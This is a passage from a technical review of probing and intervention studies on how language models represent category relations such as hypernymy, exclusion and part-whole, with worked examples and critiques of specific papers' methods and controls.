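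s(1, 0) + s(0, 1) = p + q + 2r = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1),

and the left side would have to be positive while the right side was negative. The model therefore needs a further direction, for instance one that holds the product ab, because "exactly one" equals a + b − 2ab.

This limit does not apply to single items in exclusive categories. Nothing is both a bird and a fish, so the case (1, 1) never occurs, and "exactly one of bird and fish" applies to the same things as "at least one". A probe for "exactly one" could therefore succeed without any further direction. Dog and pet are not exclusive, and all four cases occur, so a probe for them needs the further direction.

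The limit does matter for pairs of words. Suppose the first word is "sparrow" or "trout" and the second is "bird" or "fish". The pair is exclusive if exactly one of "the first word is sparrow" and "the second word is bird" is true. A linear probe on the joined vectors therefore fails, while a bilinear probe can succeed. A linear probe could still work on a hidden state taken after the model has read both words, but only if the model has already combined them.

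Some evidence suggests that models combine features in this way even without an obvious reason. In an informal experiment on Llama 2 13B, a researcher took true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Linear probes on the hidden state at the final full stop could detect with near-perfect accuracy whether exactly one of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" was true. When the researcher shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect each feature separately, but they did no better on the combination than the 75% that a probe for "at least one" gets automatically. This suggests that the direction for the combination was learned in training.

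There are reasons for doubt, though:

- Another researcher tried a similar combination, of a name and the sentiment of a review, on a different model. Preliminary accuracy reached only 75%, although the probes for the separate features exceeded 90%.
- The original data had 3,000 statements, fewer than the 5,120 dimensions of the hidden state, and the training and test statements were not independent.
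- The model may simply process one feature slightly differently when the other is present. A probe could exploit that difference even if the model never uses it.

If hidden states contain many arbitrary combinations of features, a future linear probe could classify exclusive pairs correctly by using a combination that is only a by-product of the model reading two words. The probe's accuracy would therefore not be enough to show that the model encodes exclusion.

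### A test with matched triples

A better test would compare pairs that share a word but stand in different relations. For example, dog–poodle is a case of inclusion, dog–pet of overlap and dog–cat of exclusion. Adding dog–teaspoon would give an exclusive pair whose words are not similar.

| Pair | One includes the other | Something can be both | Likely similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–poodle | Yes | Yes | High |
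| dog–pet | No | Yes | High |
| dog–cat | No | No | High |
| dog–teaspoon | No | No | Low |

A code for similarity would separate the last pair from the other three, and a code for failed inclusion would separate the first pair from the rest. Only a code for exclusion would separate the first two pairs from the last two. The similarities in the table are guesses, so a researcher would have to measure them and choose triples in which pairs like dog–pet and pairs like dog–cat are about equally similar on average.

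Human judgements would make better labels than WordNet, where siblings can overlap. People could answer a question such as "Can something be both a dog and a pet?" for each pair. The model should answer the same questions, in several wordings, so that the researcher can tell whether the embeddings fail to encode an exclusion or the model lacks that knowledge.

Overlapping pairs tend to contain words for roles, such as "pet", "gift" or "antique", while exclusive pairs often contain two words for kinds, so a probe could learn to associate "pet" with overlap without comparing it with "dog". To prevent this, each word should appear in all three relations. For example, "pet" overlaps with "dog", excludes "teaspoon" and falls under "animal". A probe given only one word of each pair should then perform at chance.

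The probe should be bilinear, and the test pairs should come from new domains, such as chair–armchair, chair–antique and chair–table. If the probe detects exclusion and accepts dog–cat, it should also accept cat–dog and poodle–cat, because both follow logically. The same kind of probe should do worse on an arbitrary combination of the two words' properties, such as whether exactly one of them has an even number of letters. Otherwise, its success on exclusion could be a by-product of reading two words.

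An intervention could then test for exclusion in a case where similarity predicts the opposite result. Kozlowski and Boutyline changed a word's hidden state w to w + 0.33‖w‖f, where f is a unit vector in a scale's direction. Moving a word along one scale also changed the model's judgements on other scales, in proportion to the cosine between the scales' directions. If a researcher added the direction for "cat" to the hidden state at "Rex" and asked "Is Rex a dog?", the same effect should make "yes" more likely, because the directions for "cat" and "dog" are probably similar. Exclusion should make "yes" less likely.

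## Is there a general code for the relation itself?

A probe for "bird" learns only one category. Researchers test whether a model encodes "is a kind of" in general by training a pair-level probe, which takes the vectors of two words, x and y, and predicts whether x is a kind of y. The hardest version of the test uses only words that did not occur in the training pairs. A probe can often reach high accuracy without comparing the two words, so high accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model has a general code.

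### Lexical memorisation

Suppose that a probe learns from these six pairs:

| Training pair | Is the first a kind of the second? |
|---|---|
| sparrow–bird | Yes |
| eagle–bird | Yes |
| trout–fish | Yes |
| sparrow–teaspoon | No |
| eagle–carpet | No |
| trout–ladder | No |

The rule "yes if the second word is 'bird' or 'fish'" fits all six. It also gets robin–bird, herring–fish, robin–teaspoon and herring–carpet right without using the first word. If the false test pairs are robin–fish and herring–bird instead, the rule gets only two of the four pairs right. So does any other rule based only on the second word, because each second word now appears in one true pair and one false pair.

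Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, call this lexical memorisation, meaning that the classifier learns that a particular word in a particular position predicts the label. They studied static vectors on five datasets, some of hypernyms and some of broader kinds of inference, such as from cause to effect. On one hypernym dataset, a classifier given only the identity of the second word had an F1 score of 0.96, and adding word vectors did not improve it. On the other four datasets, the vectors added 7 to 16 points.

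To keep classifiers from relying on memorised words, Levy and colleagues divided the vocabulary so that every test word was new. A classifier that received only the second word's vector still came within five points of the best method on four of the five datasets. It could have learned what category words look like in general. The vector for "mammal" probably resembles those for "bird" and "fish" in this respect, so the classifier could recognise it as a category word without having seen it in training.

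To confirm this, they recombined the words of true pairs into mismatches such as banana–animal. Across all methods and datasets, the classifiers accepted mismatches about 93.5% as often as true pairs, so a classifier that accepted 80% of true pairs would also accept about 75% of mismatches.

Most of these classifiers joined or subtracted the two vectors, and a linear probe on such input cannot check whether the words match. Levy and colleagues show the same limit for a linear SVM, which compares a new pair (x, y) with a training pair (x′, y′) through x·x′ + y·y′, a sum that does not include the product x·y. Adding this product reduced the ratio from 0.935 to 0.618 but barely improved overall performance.

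They suspect that static vectors may lack the information. In the phrase "animals such as cats", "such" follows "animals" and comes two places before "cats". A vector built from neighbouring words records each of these facts separately, but not that they came from the same phrase. This argument is weaker for a language model's hidden states, because the model processes the whole phrase.

Cosine similarity is another shortcut. With only a threshold to tune, it beat every trained classifier on two of the five datasets. But it cannot encode "is a kind of", because it gives sparrow–bird and bird–sparrow the same score.

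### Why new category words matter

*On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) studied this question in BERT. It started from 576 prompts that match a noun with one of nine hypernyms: bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower and vegetable. The probe received BERT's vectors for the two words, their difference and their coordinate-wise product. It also had a hidden layer, which let it compare the words. The false pairs used a related category, as in robin–fish, to keep the probe from identifying true pairs by similarity.

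| Accuracy (%) | Hypernym seen in training, hyponym new | Both words new |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT, hypernym only | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| Best static vectors, both words | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| BERT, both words | 92.8 | 58.5 |

(Cao and colleagues summarise this study the wrong way round and attribute the high score to unseen hypernyms.)

Memorising the hypernym does not explain the 92.8%, because a probe that received only the hypernym did no better than guessing. The probe could have learned a separate rule for each category instead. A small bilinear example shows how a single probe can do this. Let b and f, the vectors for "bird" and "fish", be perpendicular and of length 1, and let w_b and w_f be directions that pick out birds and fish. Then set

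W = w_b bᵀ + w_f fᵀ,

so that xᵀWb = w_b·x and xᵀWf = w_f·x.

This matrix correctly sorts birds and fish that were not in its training data. But if the vector m for "mammal" is perpendicular to b and f, then xᵀWm = 0 for every word x, so the probe gives no information about whether a dog is a mammal. W is two category probes stored in one matrix. A general code would need a matrix that turns the vector for "mammal" into a direction that picks out mammals, even when the training data contains no mammal pairs.

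Ravichander and colleagues conclude from the drop to 58.5% that their probe could find no systematic hypernymy function. However, the dataset has only nine hypernyms, and the probe saw even fewer in training because some were held out for the test. That may be too few to learn a general rule, even if BERT's vectors contain one. In a separate test, BERT filled in the hypernym correctly for 78% of the pairs that Wikipedia states in the form "x is a y", above its average. This result is expected if BERT stores many individual facts, but it does not rule out that BERT also has a general code.

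### Random labels and random vectors

A probe can also succeed because it is good at learning, whatever its input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this with a control task, which gives every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A control task for categories might label sparrow as furniture and eagle as a fish. A probe can learn this task only by memorising the label of each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

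Hewitt and Liang tested probes for grammar on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random labels with 71.2%. Adding a hidden layer raised the first figure only to 97.3%, but the second to 92.8%. Bilinear probes can also memorise a lot. One that had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on its control.

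Replacing a probe's vectors with those of an untrained network tests something different from replacing its labels with random ones. A linear probe identified parts of speech about as accurately from an untrained network (96.3%) as from ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but on random labels it scored 75.7% with the untrained network and 65.2% with ELMo. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied much more on word identity in the untrained network, so the similar part-of-speech accuracies don't show that training added almost nothing.

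*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks, arguing that predicting a fixed random label for each word may be a fairly trivial task that does not resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially with a random model, so this accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's figures of 75.7% and 65.2% for the same kind of probe also show this. Selectivity is therefore easier to interpret when comparing probes on the same vectors than when comparing models.

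As Hewitt and Liang point out, a probe can learn random labels only for words in its training data. If every test word is new, its accuracy on random labels will be at chance, so the control adds nothing to a strict split of the vocabulary. Each control excludes a different explanation:

| Control | Explanation it can exclude | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Only new words in the test | The probe memorised single words | It recognises category words |
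| A probe given only the second word | The second word gives the answer away | The two words are merely similar |
| Mismatched pairs (trout–bird) | The probe accepts any category word | It has a separate rule for each category |
| Reversed pairs (bird–sparrow) | The probe only measures similarity | It also checks which word is broader |
| Random labels | The probe can memorise any labels | The real vectors contain some other cue |
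| Random vectors | The probe only learned how common each label is | The real vectors contain some other cue |

### Six relations in three kinds of model

Cao and colleagues combine new test words with random vectors in a much larger study. They use nouns from SemCor, a collection of articles in which annotators marked the WordNet sense of each word. They leave out names, so the study covers the subset relation but not membership.

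Their probe has a matrix W_r for each relation r and scores a pair (x, y) as xᵀW_r y. A softmax turns the scores for the six relations and a seventh class, "unrelated", into probabilities. If the probe works, the words that stand in a given relation to "robin" occupy their own region of the embedding space, with flat boundaries.

The vectors come from the final layers of three models. Llama 3.1 8B is a causal model, which processes text from left to right. ModernBERT is a masked model, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. LLaDA 8B is a diffusion model, which also uses the text on both sides. The baseline is fastText, a set of static vectors.

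The training and main test data contain 2.7 million combinations of two word occurrences and a relation, including 500,000 in which the words are unrelated. These come from far fewer pairs of meanings, with 3,571 for hypernyms, 353 for wholes and 137 for antonyms. The 6.8 million combinations that Cao and colleagues cite are all indirect pairs, such as robin–animal, and are used only for testing.

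The study guards against several shortcuts. No test word appears in training in any form, so if the training data contain "body", the test data cannot contain "bodies". The two words of a pair never come from the same sentence. If robin–bird is in the data as a hypernym pair, bird–robin is not there as a hyponym pair, so the probe cannot learn to infer one from the other. Cao and colleagues also retrain each probe on random vectors and subtract the resulting score from the original. The table shows the F1 scores after this subtraction.

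| The second word is | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader (hypernym) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Narrower (hyponym) | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| The whole | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| A part | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| A synonym | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| An antonym | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

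For hypernyms in Llama, the score before subtraction is 0.49, so random vectors reach about 0.24. The vectors clearly contain something that carries over to new words, but they are much more useful for detecting whether two words are related than for identifying how they are related.

The three language models do better on all four asymmetric relations than on synonyms or antonyms. The amount of data does not explain the difference, because wholes have only 353 pairs of meanings, compared with 1,637 for synonyms. Cao and colleagues removed synonym pairs that share a dictionary form, such as bird–birds, which makes synonyms harder to recognise.

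### Direction and transitivity

To test direction, Cao and colleagues count a hypernym pair such as robin and bird as correct only if the probe labels robin–bird as broader and bird–robin as narrower. For symmetric relations (antonyms and synonyms), the label must be correct and stay the same when the words swap places. With Llama, the probe got 25% of hypernym pairs right, 18 points more than with random vectors. The gain was 7 points for wholes and parts, 5 for antonyms and 2 for synonyms.

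Some of these failures may come from the probe rather than the model. The score for "bird–robin is narrower" is

birdᵀ W_narrower robin = robinᵀ W_narrowerᵀ bird.

The score for "bird–robin is narrower" equals the score for "robin–bird is broader" if W_narrower is the transpose of W_broader. If the matrices for wholes and parts are also transposes of each other, and those for synonyms, antonyms and unrelated pairs are symmetric, the probe's labels are consistent for any vectors, even random ones. Cao and colleagues learn each matrix separately, so the probe must learn these constraints from the data. Building them in would show how often a consistent probe can get the right answer from the vectors.

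The indirect pairs that test transitivity are two to nine steps apart. Averaged over distances, Llama scored 0.15 above random vectors for hypernyms and 0.12 for hyponyms, and ModernBERT scored 0.11 and 0.06. LLaDA and fastText did worse than random vectors on both. Llama stayed above 0.10 for distances of two to six but fell below zero at nine.

Every pair in the transitivity test is either a hypernym pair or a hyponym pair, with no false pairs such as robin–furniture, so a probe could do well just by working out which word is broader. If it did only this, the most distant pairs should be easiest, because "robin" and "object" differ more in generality than "robin" and "bird". Scores instead fall with distance, which suggests that the probe also relies on similarity. Cao and colleagues offer a related explanation, that words far apart in the hierarchy tend to occur in dissimilar contexts.

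They also do not report a probe that receives only the second word. A bilinear probe can compare two words, but it does not have to. If all the vectors share a component c, so that x = c + x′, then

xᵀWy = cᵀWy + x′ᵀWy.

The term cᵀWy depends only on y, so the probe can use it to give a high score to any second word that looks like a category. Subtracting the average vector before training would largely remove this term. A comparison with random vectors cannot reveal the shortcut, because they contain no information about which new words are categories. Some of the 0.25 for Llama could therefore come from the same effect that Levy and colleagues found.

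Cao and colleagues also tried to separate the information in a word from the information in its sentence. To remove the word, they masked it, or for Llama took the vector of the preceding token. To remove the context, they changed the model's attention, which brings in information from other tokens, so that each token attended either only to itself or equally to every token it could see. For hypernyms, Llama lost 0.17 on average without the word and 0.06 without the correct context. ModernBERT lost 0.11 and 0.15, so it depended more on context. For indirect hypernyms, Llama lost 0.24 without the word but gained 0.07 without the correct context. Llama's information about distant categories therefore seems to come mainly from the word itself.

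### Parts of vehicles and parts of birds

The part-whole relation gives a clear example of what separate local codes might look like, although it is not set-like. Proietti and Lenci took 1,742 pairs such as wheel–car and subtracted the vector of the whole from that of the part, using the whitened token embeddings and unembedding vectors of Llama 2 7B. For each pair, they averaged the differences from all the other pairs to get a "part of" direction, then measured how well the pair's own difference aligned with it.

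Between 69% and 73% of the pairs had a positive inner product with the direction, but only 10% to 14% scored higher than every random pair. Proietti and Lenci then fitted separate directions for vehicles, mammals, buildings and birds. The table shows the average inner products for the unembedding vectors of the model's chat version.

| Pairs | Vehicle direction | Mammal direction | Building direction | Bird direction |
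|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 33 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Mammals | −2 | 34 | 4 | 9 |
| Buildings | −1 | 4 | 32 | −2 |
| Birds | −2 | 8 | 3 | 44 |

Each direction works for its own class but hardly at all for the others, apart from a slight overlap between mammals and birds. Proietti and Lenci therefore doubt that the model encodes a general part-whole relation.

Repeated words could explain some of this pattern. The 51 vehicle pairs involve only seven vehicles, so each vehicle appears in about seven pairs. Even if every word had an unrelated random vector, the direction would contain the vector for "car" from the other car pairs, and a held-out car pair would align with it. Whitened vectors in 4,096 dimensions have an average squared length of 4,096. If the parts are all different and the direction has length 1, the expected score is about

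(6/50 × 4,096) / √(4,096 × (1/7 + 1/50)) ≈ 19,

compared with zero for pairs from another class. Parts that recur, such as wheels, would raise it further. The observed 33 is higher, so the vectors may well contain some real structure, but a cleaner test would hold out every pair that involves a given vehicle.

A direction, like any linear probe on a difference, also scores each word separately, so it cannot show which part belongs to which whole. A pair passes if the part scores higher than the whole. If "rudder" scores high and "bicycle" scores low, rudder–bicycle passes, although bicycles have no rudders. So even the local directions separate vehicle parts from vehicles without showing that the model matches each part to the right vehicle. Mismatched pairs within a class would test this, as banana–animal did for hypernyms.

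### Telling one code from many

A test that separates a general code from local ones has to hold out whole domains. For example, a researcher could fit a bilinear probe on animals and plants and test it on tools, so that both "hammer" and "tool" are new to the probe. The false pairs should include mismatches such as hammer–vehicle and reversals such as tool–hammer. If the model has only local codes, the probe should do well on new animals but drop to chance on tools. If the domains share some structure, the drop should be smaller, and its size would probably depend on how closely the new domain resembles the training domains. Sakata and colleagues' hierarchical maps suggest a mixed answer, since the maps' accuracy transferred between domains better than their interventions did.

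The rank of W is another clue to whether the code is general. In the example W = w_b bᵀ + w_f fᵀ, each category adds a term, so a matrix made of local codes for unrelated categories needs a higher rank as categories are added. A general rule can keep the same rank. Researchers could therefore limit the rank of W, add more categories to the training data, and check whether accuracy falls. Hewitt and Liang found that limiting a linear probe to rank 10 reduced its accuracy on random labels from 71.2% to 64.0%, but its accuracy on parts of speech only from 97.2% to 97.0%. A low rank would not prove that the code is general, because related categories can share directions.

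Researchers could also fit one matrix on animals and another on tools, then compare their scores for the same pairs of foods. If both matrices capture the same rule, their scores should agree on which pairs are true, even when the false pairs are near misses such as carrot–fruit. If the scores stop agreeing when all the false pairs are near misses, that would suggest the matrices capture similarity or generality instead.

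## Does the model use this structure when it answers?

A probe can read a category from a hidden state even if the model doesn't use that information to answer. Suppose that two coordinates of a hidden state, x₁ and x₂, are both 1 for bird words and 0 for all other words, and that the later layers answer "yes" to "Is it a bird?" whenever x₁ ≥ 1. A probe on x₂ classifies every word correctly, but changing x₂ never changes the answer. x₂ may help with another prediction, such as whether "wings" will appear later, or it may be a by-product of training.

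### Sufficiency and necessity

Researchers intervene on a hidden state in three main ways. Patching copies a vector, or part of one, from one run of the model into another. Ablation removes part of a vector, usually by setting it to zero. A directional edit adds or subtracts a concept direction.

Patching and directional edits mainly test sufficiency, or whether the change is enough to produce the new answer. The causality scores of the hierarchical maps also measure sufficiency. Ablation tests necessity, or whether the model needs the removed part to give the answer.

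A coordinate can be sufficient without being necessary. If the model answers "yes" when either x₁ or x₂ is at least 1, setting one of them to 1 at "trout" is enough to get a "yes". But setting one of them to 0 at "sparrow" doesn't change the answer, because the other is still at least 1. If the model instead answers "yes" only when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, both coordinates are necessary and neither is sufficient. So the model may still use a coordinate even if ablating or editing it doesn't change the answer.

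Successful interventions need controls. Suppose that a model answers "yes" to "Is a trout a bird?" after a researcher adds the direction for "bird" at "trout". Three checks help to show whether the direction has the meaning that the researcher gave it:

- **Random directions of equal size.** If these change the answer as often, the model is reacting to the size of the edit. This is a weak control, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost anything that the later layers read.
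- **Unrelated categories.** Adding the direction for "tool" should not turn a trout into a bird. This is a harder test, because the model's own vectors vary along that direction.
- **Side effects on other answers.** The edited model should still say that a trout is an animal and is not a tool. If it now says "yes" to everything, the edit has only made "yes" more likely.

### Do robins inherit what is true of birds?

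A model that uses the subset relation should extend a new fact about birds to robins. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2025) tested this with questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?". "Daxable" is an invented word, so the model cannot recall the answer. It could say "yes" because robins are birds (taxonomy) or because robins resemble birds (similarity). Earlier experiments found that similarity also affects people's inferences, since they extend new properties from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agree that penguins are birds.

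To separate the two explanations, Rodriguez and colleagues combined 2,016 true pairs with an equal number of false ones. Half of the false pairs use the non-members most similar to the category (a bee for birds), and half use the least similar (a cabinet for birds). They measured similarity both with word-sense vectors derived from text and with vectors fitted to people's choices of the odd one out among three objects.

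Four instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families answered 79% to 90% of the pairs correctly. They were more inclined to say "yes" when the two nouns were similar, for both members and non-members. The correlation between this inclination and similarity was 0.59 to 0.68 for the human-based measure and 0.26 to 0.42 for the text-based one. The higher figures probably overstate the role of similarity, because the human-based vector for "bird" is the average of the vectors for individual birds, so birds are similar to it by construction.

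Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the hidden state that affects these answers. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns a subspace and swaps its contents between two prompts. If P is the projection onto the subspace, the swap is

h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base).

Suppose the base prompt asks about birds and orchids, and the source prompt about birds and robins. If the subspace holds the answer to "Is the second a kind of the first?", the swap should make the model say that orchids are daxable. The source prompt can also come from another domain, such as toys and dolls. The score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer. A swap that did nothing would score about 50%, because for half of the sources, the predicted answer is the one the model already gave.

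Swaps worked best around the last token of the second noun, in layer 10 of Mistral and layers 10 to 20 of the larger Gemma model. They worked poorly at the first noun, because the model processes "birds" before "orchids". The subspace at "orchids" can't simply hold the final answer, because the answer also depends on the second "daxable", which the model has not yet processed. When the two properties differ, the models mostly answer "no".

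Because the search learns from examples, it might find a subspace that produces any desired output. As a control, Rodriguez and colleagues trained the search to make the models prefer "chart" for "yes" and "view" for "no", and the scores were always lower. They then tested the original subspaces on only the hard pairs (dissimilar members and similar non-members). The table gives the best score for each model.

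| Model | Text-based similarity: all pairs | Text-based: hard pairs | Human-based similarity: all pairs | Human-based: hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The scores fall on hard pairs but stay above 50%, so similarity alone does not explain the swaps. They fall even though the training pairs were balanced so that only taxonomy predicted the answer. When Rodriguez and colleagues trained only on easy pairs, where taxonomy and similarity agree, the scores on hard pairs also dropped substantially. They conclude that taxonomy and similarity both contribute and that the models' representations entangle the two.

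The "entangled" result may come from a single signal for "is a kind of" that is strong for typical members and weak for unusual ones, rather than from two signals in one place. A swap copies whatever the model computed about the source pair, including its mistakes. Gemma 2 9B answered 85% of the human-based pairs correctly without a swap. If hard pairs make up half of the data and account for nearly all the mistakes, the model gets about 70% of the hard pairs right, close to the swap score of 0.67.

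The study also does not show that the subspace works for new categories. The data has only 44 broad categories, and 3,000 of the 4,032 pairs went into training, so the test pairs probably use the same categories as the training pairs.

### Why hypernymy resists ablation

Diera and Scherp combine injection and ablation for four relations in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They put each word pair into a short sentence, average the hidden states over its tokens, and train a linear probe at every layer to classify the pair as one of the four relations or as random. The probe at the best layer identified 54% of hypernym pairs in Pythia, 56% in GPT-2 and 75% in Llama. For hyponym pairs, the figures were 58%, 64% and 84%. Random guessing among the five classes would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy was spread across the middle layers, with no single layer clearly standing out.

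For the interventions, they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In Llama, they selected the 256 of 32,768 features with the largest probe weights for each relation. To test sufficiency, they injected these features into random pairs and measured how many more pairs the probe assigned to the relation. To test necessity, they set the features to zero in true pairs and counted how many the probe no longer assigned to the relation. They also measured the margin, which is the relation's score minus the highest score among the other three relations, in standardised units.

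| Relation in Llama 3.1 8B | Gain after injection (percentage points) | Lost after ablation | Change in margin after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 69 | 35% | −0.18 |
| Hyponymy | 75 | 41% | −0.94 |
| Antonymy | 79 | 62% | −0.49 |
| Synonymy | 66 | 24% | −0.35 |

Injection works about equally well for hypernymy and hyponymy, but ablation reduces the margin for hyponymy five times as much. Diera and Scherp explain this by redundancy. If many features carry hypernymy, a few hundred are enough to create the signal, but removing them leaves others in place. Hyponymy would depend on a smaller set. They see the same pattern when they reverse the words and swap the labels, which lowers Llama's accuracy by 7 percentage points for hypernymy and 24 for hyponymy.

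Another explanation is that hypernymy and hyponymy share features. If some features indicate only that one word is a kind of the other, in either direction, removing them lowers the scores for both relations. For example, if the hypernymy score fell from 5 to 3 and the hyponymy score from 4 to 2.2, the margin would shrink only from 1 to 0.8. The effects of the removed features could also cancel out. Diera and Scherp rank features by the absolute value of their weights, so the 256 features can include some that count against hypernymy. Removing one feature that adds 3 to the score and another that subtracts 2.6 would lower it by only 0.4. Publishing the score for each relation separately, and removing only the features that support hypernymy, would help distinguish these explanations.

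The direction of the asymmetry is also uncertain, because Diera and Scherp give dog–animal as an example of hypernymy when they describe their data, but animal–dog when they describe the reversal test.

More importantly, they measure all these effects on the probe, and they say they claim no effect on the model's predictions. Measuring on the probe also weakens their control. Random features had less than 10% of the effect of the chosen features, but they had picked the chosen features for their large weights in the same probe, so random features would move the probe less even if the model used neither set. In the two smaller models, the effects were weak or unstable. To test whether Llama uses the chosen features, one could ablate them and then ask it whether a sparrow is a bird.

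### Heads that select and heads that copy

Attention heads show more directly what the model does with a category. Each head, a component of a layer, brings information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a query vector q from the hidden state at the current position and a key vector k from the hidden state at each earlier position, then takes most of its information from positions where q·k is large. Apart from an adjustment for word order, q·k is a bilinear score of the two hidden states. A fixed q works like a concept direction applied to the keys.

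Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found attention heads in Llama-70B whose queries encode a category. Suppose one prompt lists objects and asks for the fruit, and another lists different objects and asks for the vehicle. They found that copying the queries of selected heads from the end of the fruit prompt into the vehicle prompt tended to make the model choose the fruit from the second list.

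They chose the heads with a learned mask on 1,024 examples and tested the swap on 512 others that the model normally answers correctly. A swap succeeds if it makes the intended item the most probable one on the list. The success rate was 0.863 for kinds of object. The same heads scored 0.836 for people's professions, 0.576 for the country of a landmark, 0.504 for nationality, and only 0.041 for words that rhyme. The heads therefore select items by many categories of meaning, but not by every property. The success rate was still close to 0.8 with seven other items on the list.

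The swap worked poorly when the question came before the list. In that order, the model can check each item as it reads it and store the result there, so it relies less on the query at the end. Sen Sharma and colleagues compare this to eager evaluation in programming, and checking the items at the end to lazy evaluation. Because the model has two ways to do the same task, whether a head is necessary can depend on the order of the question and the list.

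The filter-head experiments are good evidence that a model uses a category to choose an answer. But the lists mix items from distinct categories, such as fruits and vehicles, so a query that matches anything similar to fruit would also select the right item. A list with a carrot and an apple would test membership better. The swaps also don't test whether the model can infer that one category includes another.

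Heads found with category prompts don't always deal with categories. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) studies prompts that begin with a true but irrelevant sentence, as in "The trout is a kind of fish. The sparrow is a kind of". The earlier sentence makes "fish" more likely as the next word. Zheng and Shi measure the model's preference for the right answer as the difference between the two words' scores before the softmax. In Llama 3.1 8B, such sentences reduced this difference by at least 0.5 in 496 of 600 taxonomy tests.

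Zheng and Shi searched for 80 heads whose removal restores the preference. A recovery of 1 means removing the heads fully restores the preference. The table shows the results for the taxonomy tests, which cover animals, plants, artefacts, food and vehicles.

| Where the search looked for heads | Recovery on taxonomy |
|---|---|
| All types of relation together | 1.531 |
| The same type of taxonomy pair, such as animals | 1.361 |
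| All taxonomy pairs | 0.943 |
| All taxonomy pairs, leaving out the heads from the search on all relations | 0.997 |

Removing these heads makes "bird" more likely relative to "fish", so the model must get the correct category from somewhere else. The heads copy words from the context. The set that helps most with taxonomy came from a search that also included capitals, colours and parts of objects, which suggests that much of this copying has little to do with categories. Some of it may still be specific to taxonomy, because leaving out the shared heads did not weaken the taxonomy set, although it did weaken the average over all four families of relations.

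The controls support a real effect on copying. Across all relations, removing 80 random heads gave a recovery of −0.091, and removing random heads from the same layers gave −0.321. Zheng and Shi also tested ordinary completions without a distracting sentence. The correct word was among the model's top three in 84.1% of cases without the shared heads and 82.9% with them. However, those completions covered topics such as landmarks and companies, so they do not show whether the model can still classify a sparrow as a bird. Recovery for taxonomy also depended on wording, falling from 1.721 to 0.968 when the template changed.

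### What a linear restriction does and does not repair

Distributed alignment search tests a causal hypothesis about how a model answers, such as "the model first works out whether a robin is a kind of bird, then uses the result to answer". It looks for a map between the model's hidden states and the variables in the hypothesis. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can take any form, it can fit almost any hypothesis to almost any network.

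The proof assumes, among other things, that each input has its own hidden state and that every output is reachable from some hidden state. A flexible enough map can then work like a lookup table. It sorts the hidden states by the value that the proposed explanation assigns to each input, and after a swap it returns a state that produces the predicted answer. This could work just as well for an unrelated explanation, such as that the model counts the letters in "robin".

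Such maps can be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With a non-linear map, swaps gave the predicted answer in 100% of cases, even in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. But the non-linear map failed when the test used names that did not occur in training.

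Rodriguez and colleagues restrict the map to rotations, which rules out lookup tables of this kind. In the same experiment, a linear map scored almost perfectly only on the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's accuracy during training. But Sutter and colleagues found that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

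The restriction also assumes that the model encodes the variable linearly, so it cannot test that assumption. On a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, the score for a linear map fell in the third layer of a small network, while the score for a non-linear map stayed close to perfect. The scores alone do not show whether the network encoded the variable non-linearly in that layer or the non-linear map computed the variable itself.

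Nor does linearity guarantee that a swap uses the model's normal route. Suppose that a hidden state has two coordinates (a, b). The first is 1 for birds and −1 for fish, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for every word, although the later layers would answer "bird" if it ever reached 1. Now swap along the direction u = (1, 1)/√2, with sparrow (1, 0) as the source and trout (−1, 0) as the base:

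trout + [u·(sparrow − trout)]u = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The model now labels the trout a bird, and the same swap would work for birds and fish outside the training data. But the model never uses a, and b never varies in normal use. Swapping each coordinate separately would reveal the problem, because neither swap would change the answer.

### States that no prompt produces

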